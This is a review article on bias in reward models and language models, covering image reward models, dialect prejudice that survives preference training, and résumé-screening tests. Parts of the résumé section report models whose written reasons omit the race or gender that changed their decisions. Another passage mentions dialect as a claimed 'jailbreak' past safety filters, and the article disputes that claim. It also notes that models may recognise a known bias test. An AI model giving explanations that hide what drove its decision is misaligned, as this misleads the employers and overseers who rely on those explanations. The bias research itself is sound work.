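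Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model, Beaver, never gave that kind of answer the highest score, while another, Pythia 1B, did so very often. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed which opinions they matched.

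### Reward models for pictures

Developers of image generators use reward models to filter training pictures, tune the generator and choose among its outputs. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the people in a picture when software tries to raise the score a reward model gives it. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted only the random noise it starts from, step by step, to raise the finished picture's score.

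PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pictures, had the strongest sexualising effect. The prompts described everyday scenes, such as a woman holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and in some pictures of women, the clothing disappeared as the score rose.

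Optimising pictures for other reward models changed people's race. The researchers found starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the picture to score higher on a reward model. With HPS, another reward model trained on human choices, 89% of the pictures of non-white people became pictures of people whom a classifier labelled white. With a third reward model, ImageReward, the figure was 76%, and more than 39% of the women became men. People who started out white nearly always stayed white.

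The classifier relied on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. HPS is also built on CLIP, so shared errors may have inflated the figure for HPS. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-white people mostly stayed non-white. This suggests that the reward models' scores caused the change, since the optimisation method was otherwise the same.

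Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in a person's race or gender. Men and women each tended to score higher in jobs done mostly by their own gender. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, and the reverse did not happen in mostly male jobs. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even when the caption was an insult such as "dishonest", so they were scoring pictures of white people higher regardless of the caption, rather than associating white people with good qualities in particular.

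None of this shows that the people who chose the pictures had the same biases. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, came closer by testing people and reward models for the same bias, in favour of attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one. They did this even when told to judge only image quality, though less strongly than when told to judge by taste.

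The researchers then used software to alter 40 features of faces one at a time. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and two versions of HPS, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put less emphasis on taste. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP, on which several of these reward models are built, so the bias probably came from the preference data. Optimising for HPS produced attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. Tuning two generators on preference scores also made the faces in their images younger and more often female.

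Two proposed repairs adjust the score itself. Mannering and colleagues fitted a correction for each face's estimated attractiveness, which in one case reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the score from 0.33 to 0.09. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* finds the directions in a CLIP-based reward model's internal numbers that correspond to perceived demographics and removes them before calculating the score. This resembles the earlier repair for gender in word vectors.

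### Does the bias come from the preference data or the base model?

Kumar and colleagues concluded that reward models learn their bias mainly from the preference data. The base models favoured different identities. Google's Flan-T5, for example, strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit votes, they all favoured "woman" over the other gender statements and "black" over the other racial ones.

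Christian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words about achievement and relationships differently, even when trained on identical preference data. The base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave those words.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Christian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward models scored | Identical answers with different statements of race or gender | Single words about achievement or relationships |
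| Base models compared | Six, including Flan-T5, Falcon and Llama 2 | Mainly Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 |
| Comparisons used in training | Roughly 10,000 per Reddit forum | 13,000 to 106,000 |
| Result | The models came to favour the same identities | The gap narrowed, and mostly closed at about 100,000 |

The two studies measured different things, which partly explains why 10,000 comparisons were enough in one and 50,000 were too few in the other. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at which identity won, and two reward models can both favour "woman" while differing in how strongly they do so. Their six models did differ in strength on the legal-advice data, where the average distance of the gender win rates from 50% ranged from 36 to 48 percentage points. Christian and colleagues measured the size of the difference between models, which is a stricter test of whether the models have become alike.

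The content of the data may also matter. People often describe themselves in Reddit comments, so a reward model could learn something about such statements from the votes. Few comparisons of chatbot answers bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so the base model's leaning can have more influence there. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

The training curves also suggest that the base model's influence fades unevenly. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first measurement, narrowed over the first third of training and then levelled off without closing. It was much smaller in models trained on 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. But the amount of data is not the only factor, because the gap was still large in a pair of published reward models that other developers had trained on more than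 630,000 comparisons. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

Another way to settle the question is to compare models that have the same base model but were trained on different data. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) did this with PickScore and an early version of HPS, which both started from CLIP. It used all three models to score pictures of men and women doing the same things, with captions that did not mention gender. CLIP favoured women by 0.07 standard deviations and PickScore favoured them by 0.12, while HPS favoured men by 0.60.

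The preference data leaned the same way. In the dataset behind HPS, people chose the picture of a man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In the dataset behind PickScore, they chose the picture of a woman more often for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence on their own. If a coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

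An experiment by Cai and colleagues is much more convincing. They built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman doing the same thing. The man always won in the first dataset and the woman in the second. Training CLIP as a reward model on the first dataset made it favour men by 1.53 standard deviations, and training it on the second made it favour women by 0.74. The base model and the pictures were the same, so the difference in bias came from the choice of winner.

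The reward models' bias also showed up in a video generator tuned with them. Before tuning, men appeared in about 90% of its videos when the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender. Tuning with HPS raised the figure to 96%, and tuning with PickScore lowered it to 69%. PickScore's small preference for women was followed by a large drop in the share of videos showing men. Some of that drop could have another cause, because the researchers did not also tune the generator with a neutral reward model.

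The evidence about race is less clear. Magid and colleagues found that optimising for CLIP, which had no training on preferences, also made the people white in 36% of pictures of non-white people. Some of the bias in HPS may therefore predate the involvement of raters, although the figure for HPS was much higher. But in Cai and colleagues' tests, the early version of HPS gave white people slightly lower scores than an even split between ethnic groups would imply. The two teams used different pictures, one mainly of faces and people at work and the other of everyday activities, and a reward model's racial bias may depend on the scene.

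Preference data can therefore give a reward model a gender bias, and a base model's leanings can survive preference training. Neither finding shows that raters were prejudiced. Reddit's voters were not paid raters, and a comment can collect votes because it appeared early or made people laugh. Even a rater who ignores gender will favour men if the generator drew the men better. Mannering and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation for attractiveness by comparing real photographs, but their participants were not the people whose choices trained the reward models.

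None of these audits did the same for race or gender. To show that a reward model had inherited its raters' prejudice, researchers would need to measure the raters' attitudes, have all the raters judge the same pairs of equally good answers, and train copies of one base model on the choices of more and less prejudiced raters. If the copies then differed in how they scored a group, the base model and the answers could not explain the difference.

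## What human feedback removes and what it leaves hidden

Some of a chatbot's prejudices come from its base model, which learns stereotypes from text before preference training begins. Those stereotypes can be overt, appearing when a prompt names a group, or covert, appearing only when something such as a dialect implies the group. Human feedback seems to have reduced overt racial stereotypes in some widely used models, but there is little sign that it has reduced covert ones.

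### One message in two dialects

Since the 1960s, linguists have used the matched-guise technique to study prejudice. They play people recordings of the same message in two languages or dialects and ask what each speaker is like. Because the message stays the same, a difference in the answers reflects attitudes to the language or dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models and called it matched-guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave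 to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets,

association score = (1/n) × Σ ln [P(x after the AAE version) / P(x after the standard version)].

Suppose there are two pairs. In the first, "lazy" has a probability of 0.6% after the AAE version and 0.3% after the standard one. In the second, its probability is 0.4% after both. The score is (ln 2 + ln 1)/2, or about 0.35, so "lazy" is typically about 1.4 times as likely after AAE. A negative score would mean the adjective is typically more likely after the standard version.

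The researchers averaged the scores over several prompts, because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is closer to real use. The translated pairs are better evidence about dialect itself, because the unrelated tweets may also differ in topic. The two sets gave similar results overall.

### Stereotypes, jobs and verdicts

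Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associated with Black people. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which American students chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. When a prompt named Black people, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When dialect was the only clue to race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

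The paper calls these covert stereotypes more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The two are not directly comparable, because the students described a group by name while the models responded to a dialect. People also judge dialects harshly. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, listeners found a Black speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when he gave his alibi in AAE. The results therefore show that the models share a prejudice with people, but not that the models' prejudice is worse.

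A general bias against non-standard English does not explain the pattern well. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text that deviated from the standard in other ways, and neither accounted for the results. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that the models showed similar but weaker biases against Appalachian and Indian English. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

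To test decisions with the same method, the researchers replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models linked AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. The association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige across occupations. A table in an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), shows that the link with prestige was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, which associated AAE strongly with music and entertainment.

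In imaginary trials, the models had to decide whether to convict someone of an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for Standard American English. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so the rates themselves mean little, and no court decides cases this way. But the differences show that dialect can change a model's decision even when it is irrelevant.

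### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues used two measures to compare GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. Favourability is the average rating of the five adjectives with the model's highest association scores, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of Black Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives.

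| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names the race | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability when only dialect implies it | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength when the prompt names the race | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength when only dialect implies it | 0.153 | 0.187 |

(The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign. The earlier version has −0.22, which fits the reported test statistic.)

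Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. The gap between overt and covert favourability more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, only because overt stereotypes improved. Hofmann and colleagues are describing this wider gap when they write that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy. They did not find that it made covert prejudice worse. A developer who tests only for overt prejudice could therefore conclude that the problem has gone. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice.

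The comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest change in covert prejudice. More importantly, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback. GPT-3.5 had also learned from example answers, and OpenAI may have changed other things.

### One model before and after preference training

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a base model, on Anthropic's public preference data about helpful and harmless answers. They used DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from the recorded choices, and RLOO, which uses a reward model. They then repeated the matched-guise test on each copy.

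Unexpectedly, Llama 3 initially associated both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues found almost wholly negative associations with AAE in older models, so covert stereotypes vary between models. None of the three methods changed Llama 3's pattern much, nor did training for three times as long or using two other preference datasets. Mistral 7B began with a different pattern and also kept it. Nearly every version of the models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects were unrelated.

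Llama 3's associations were harder to shift when Barnhart and colleagues first trained it on example answers, as companies usually do. Preference training raised the average adjective's association with African American English by 0.175 without this earlier stage, but by only 0.053 with it. These averages alone don't show whether prejudice changed, because an equal rise for "brilliant" and "lazy" makes a model neither more nor less prejudiced. For jobs, the average change was larger after the earlier stage, but the scores of different jobs moved together more closely, so their order changed less.

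The experiment was small by commercial standards. Barnhart and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA that needs less computing power. Training all of a larger model might have a larger effect, so they also tested Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained much more extensively. Its associations depended less on how favourable an adjective was, but it linked almost every adjective, good or bad, more with Standard American English than with African American English (AAE). The researchers count this as a new bias, but it could also mean only that the model is less likely to produce any of the listed adjectives after an AAE tweet.

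A more basic limitation is that the preference datasets dealt with helpfulness and safety and were not designed to change how a model judges speakers of a dialect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary preference training leaves covert prejudice in place, but it only weakly supports the claim that no preference training could remove it.

Overt prejudice changed more easily than covert prejudice in these experiments, but it did not disappear. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African Americans, when the group was named explicitly, remained unfavourable on average. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found similar persistence when they tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to paired sentences, such as one that calls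 Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed mostly within the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through training on example answers, preference data and tasks with checkable solutions.

The preference was stronger where the pretraining text paired the stereotyped words more often, which suggests that the models learned it from that text. Yahia and colleagues did not test dialect, and the largest model they followed through all these stages had 13 billion parameters. But their results suggest that preference training does not always produce the large overt improvement seen in GPT-3.5.

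### When "black" could be a colour

When feedback teaches a model to avoid racial stereotypes in answers to direct questions, the lesson does not extend to indirect ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aligned but Blind* that this is because the trained model often fails to detect that race is involved. They compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B, which have the same pretraining. They used explicit prompts to ask whether the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", and implicit prompts to have it pair the words itself.

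Agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the Instruct version. On the implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. Meta's post-training therefore made the model more likely to reject openly stated stereotypes but also more likely to produce them in response to implicit prompts.

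The second result is not clearly about race, because nothing in a list of words such as "black", "white", "rifle" and "guilty" shows that the first two refer to people. When the researchers told the Instruct model that the words were colours, its answers hardly changed (93.6%). When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5%, so the model gave the negative words more often to the white names. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. Under a narrower definition, much of the 91.4% could reflect the old symbolism of black and white.

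The ambiguity of "black" and "white" is central to Sun and colleagues' explanation. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a word) for these two words from the implicit prompts. They then inserted them into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with activations from the Instruct version and leaned very slightly towards race with those from the base version. They suggest that safeguards against racist answers operate only when the model represents race, and that ambiguous words don't trigger them.

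Researchers tested this by making the 8B Instruct model represent race more strongly. In one experiment, they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with those from a prompt that read "Race: black and white". The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations worked best in the model's early layers, the first steps of its processing. In another experiment, they trained the model on 431 ambiguous questions with answers that treated the two words as races, which reduced the share to 42.4%.

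The first experiment is the better test of the mechanism because some of the answers in the second discussed racial inequality at work, so the model could have learned to be wary of unfairness as well as to notice race. Training only the early layers worked equally well on the implicit prompts and also cut agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. Before this training, the smaller model did not share the 70B model's low rate of explicit bias.

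None of these experiments used dialect. The same mechanism could explain why AAE brings out stereotypes that the word "Black" does not, but testing this would require strengthening a model's representation of race while it reads AAE.

### Tests of newer models

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave more recent models a similar pairing test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A score of 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means every pairing reversed it. They ran the test with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

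| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude result is clearer evidence because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning reduced bias most for the stereotype that links Black people with guilt, and hardly at all for skin tone, where the test used words such as "dark" and "light" that also have ordinary meanings. This fits the idea that a model corrects a stereotype when the words clearly refer to people. However, the test is well known, and a model that recognises it could balance its answers without treating anyone more fairly elsewhere.

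Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts than when they rate them separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model they call GPT-4.0-mini. When the models rated the tweets separately, the standard versions generally scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Most of these differences grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get more dialect bias than tests of single texts would reveal.

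Some of the largest differences were in "articulation", "incoherence" and "unsophistication". The models rated the tweets, not their writers, so low scores for sophistication may partly reflect an informal style. Casual tweets in Standard American English would have been a useful control.

Naming the dialect in the prompt did not reliably help. In side-by-side ratings, it made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. Safeguards against insulting a race may not cover a prompt that labels a tweet as AAE, because the label names a way of writing. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that models are more careful when a prompt mentions race openly.

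Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the differences shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. In side-by-side ratings, they shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper contradicts itself about which traits improved, listing intelligence among both the successes and the failures. The training used only scores from separate ratings, which may be why the benefit carried over poorly to side-by-side ratings.

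*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) studied how models treat users who state their race or imply it through dialect. The study asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. Qwen always complied, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. When the user instead gave the instruction in African American English, Gemma's failure rate differed by only 0.6 points from its rate for a standard instruction.

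Haq and Saldías attribute the failures to safety filters that react to explicit words about identity, and describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets past them. Their figures offer limited support for this. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the user who claimed to be white received the most. In the rest, Gemma mostly made conversation or asked for the full prompt. Answers to the AAE instruction were more negative in tone, but by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The dialect cue was also a single artificial instruction beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The results better support the finding that changing one word in a user's description of themselves changed how often Gemma did what they asked, while a hint of dialect had little effect.

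None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and none of the dialect studies tested Claude or Gemini. Tests that use names can't substitute for dialect tests, because a model may respond to "DeShawn" on a résumé quite differently than to African American English (AAE).

### What a rater does not see

Evidence from Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo suggests that much of this prejudice comes from pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues note that the web contains parodies of AAE as well as openly racist text. Developers know about the openly racist text, so they filter some of it out and train models not to produce more. But the commonly used preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

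Raters can easily miss dialect prejudice because they usually compare two answers to the same prompt, while the prejudice is a difference between answers to two prompts. Suppose a chatbot suggests working as a cook or a guard when a user asks for career ideas in African American English, but suggests psychology or economics when another user asks the same thing in Standard American English. Both answers are polite and reasonable, so a rater who sees only one of the conversations has no reason to object, even if they strongly oppose racism.

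The formula for preference training gives the same result. If the ratings don't lead the reward model to score "cook" and "economist" differently for this user, the reward gap is zero and the odds from pretraining stay the same. But raters can see what is wrong with an overtly racist answer and mark it down, and training then makes such answers rarer.

Showing raters more AAE would not be enough. Barnhart and colleagues used software to translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's preference examples into AAE and trained Llama 3 on them. The model's associations shifted towards AAE in general, but the underlying pattern remained. Each example still compared two answers to the same prompt, so the examples contained no information about whether the model would answer a speaker of another dialect differently.

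Raters can still add bias of their own, which may partly explain why most reward models give lower scores to AAE written by software. Those scores concern how a chatbot writes, however. For its judgements about people who speak AAE, the evidence suggests that raters mostly fail to remove a prejudice the model already had.

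## Résumé tests in which newer models favour women and Black applicants

Recent résumé tests of language models have repeatedly found a small advantage for applicants with distinctively Black names, and a similar one for women. Most of these are matched-pair tests that vary the applicant's name. A model can favour applicants with distinctively Black names and still link African American English with low-status jobs.

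### The change since 2023

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on real advertisements for entry-level jobs, each paired with a fictitious candidate. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. For race, every model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For gender, thirteen of the models judged 48,048 pairs. The table shows seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points. "None" means no statistically significant gap.

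| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs in which the two names got different answers (race test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | none | 5.80 for women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 15.2% |
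| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | none | none | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 5.9% |

Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none favoured white ones, though two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Ten of the twelve newer models in the gender test favoured women.

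OpenAI's models first favoured white names, then Black names, and then showed no overall gap. Names could still have affected individual decisions without producing a gap. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the white-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named one in 904. Some of these differences may be random, since commercial services do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, but the model may also respond to individual names in ways that cancel out when results are averaged by race.

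Gao and colleagues compare these gaps with the experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. They put the employers' preference for white names at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation, and conclude that GPT-3.5's gap was larger. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment, which would make the two gaps about equal. How large GPT-3.5's gap looks also depends on whether one compares interviews or rejections, because the model accepted 91% of candidates. It gave white names only about 2% more interviews but rejected Black names about a quarter more often.

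The claim of a reversal rests on a single model from 2023, and other evidence on gender complicates it. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. The preference for women may therefore have begun earlier in some models, or it may depend on how the question is asked.

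### Reasons that leave out race and gender

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations. Another language model read a few applications and suggested details that might matter, such as gender. Software then wrote two versions of each application that differed in that detail, and the model being tested decided on both and gave its reasons.

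As in other matched-pair tests, the evidence comes from pairs in which the two versions of an application receive different decisions. If a model accepts 60 of 1,000 applicants only when they are presented as women and 20 only when they are presented as men, the effect is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points in favour of women.

The researchers tested seven models on applications for a software engineering job, a loan and a university place. The race and gender effects were between 2.7 and 5.1 points in hiring, and some reached about 6 in the other two tasks. In six of the models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The researchers reported the seventh, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, separately. Some of the 43 effects are the same bias tested in different ways, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name. Counting each model once per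 task leaves 12 gender effects and 10 racial ones, all in the same directions.

The models rarely cited race or gender as a reason, but this is partly a result of the method, which discards an effect if the model cites race or gender in more than 30% of the changed decisions. Grok mentioned race much more openly than the others, so the method excluded some of its effects.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides better evidence that the explanations are incomplete. It examines 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

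An employer who reads such explanations would have no reason to suspect bias, and may follow the recommendations. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without suggestions from a simulated AI system. They showed little racial bias when choosing on their own, but mirrored the system's bias when it made suggestions.

### Why the University of Washington found the opposite

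*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an earlier study from the same university, is often cited as proof that language models prefer white applicants. The three models it tested favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and they never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often one group came out ahead, so they are not comparable with a 2-point gap in interview rates.

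The models were also embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a whole document into a list of numbers, much as word vectors do for a single word, and software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. What a chatbot learns about treating people fairly can affect its answer when it is asked whether to interview someone, but an embedding model isn't asked that question. If white-associated names and job descriptions tend to appear in similar kinds of text, a white name could bring a résumé closer to the job. Both sets of results can therefore be right, and an employer could get opposite biases from a search tool and a chatbot.

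### Realistic details and questions about pay

Small changes to the task can also make a bias appear or disappear in the same chatbot. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 points or less. They then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small's gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

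Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. The researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this preference, but the gaps remained about as large.

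Models can instead favour men when asked to estimate pay. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Men got higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

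The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. When 300 résumés had the same wording for both genders, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the wording for the rest.

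Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini. The model was more willing to interview women, but as an ordinary recruiter it valued the male versions at $899 more on average. Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models, most of which hired women more often but offered them less pay. An employer that tested only interview decisions would miss a bias that could affect the women it hired.

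### Editing a model's internal activity

Because instructions not to discriminate were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how a model processes a résumé. They ran four open models on short texts about people of different races. For each race, they averaged the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The difference between the two averages was a "race direction", and they found a gender direction in the same way.

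When the model reads a new résumé, software measures how far its activations lie along each direction and moves them to a neutral midpoint. For one direction, the new activations are

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 3 for texts about white people and 1 for texts about Black people, so that b is 2. A résumé at 2.7 and another at 0.8 both move to 2, and the rest of what the activations represent stays the same. The software repeats this for every word or word fragment and at every layer of the model.

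The edit usually reduced gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and that this affected their decisions. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3.

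The repair requires access to a model's activations, so the developer of a commercial chatbot could apply it, but an employer using the chatbot could not. It also covers only the groups for which somebody has found a direction in those activations. In this study, those were Black and white people, and men and women.

Even completely removing bias based on names would not guarantee similar selection rates, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications and had language models score them. GPT-4o, one of the models that favoured Black names when everything else was equal, gave a score at or above its median to 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants.

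The applicants may have differed in qualifications, or the model may have rewarded details more common among some groups. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and reported that their own product was fairer and more accurate, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of products.

### Explanations for the reversal

Differences in prompt wording help explain why studies disagree, but they cannot explain the change Gao and colleagues found, because every model got the same prompt.

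One possible cause is that newer models learned from newer text, which may contain more discussion of discrimination in hiring. Gao and colleagues took their names from well-known experiments on that subject, so a model might associate those names with tests for bias. Nobody has checked this, and OpenAI has not released the base models that would show what GPT-3.5 and its successors had learned before further training.

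The explanation researchers mention most often is over-correction, in which developers train models not to disadvantage women and minorities, and the models end up favouring them. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training (all training after pretraining) caused the reversal. Arcuschin and colleagues list over-correction as an unproven hypothesis and say a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version.

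*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, and each résumé explicitly stated the person's gender, race and disability status. The left half of the table gives the chance, calculated from the study's regression results, that a model would pick the first person over an equally qualified rival. The right half converts that preference into the number of extra years of education that would have the same effect.

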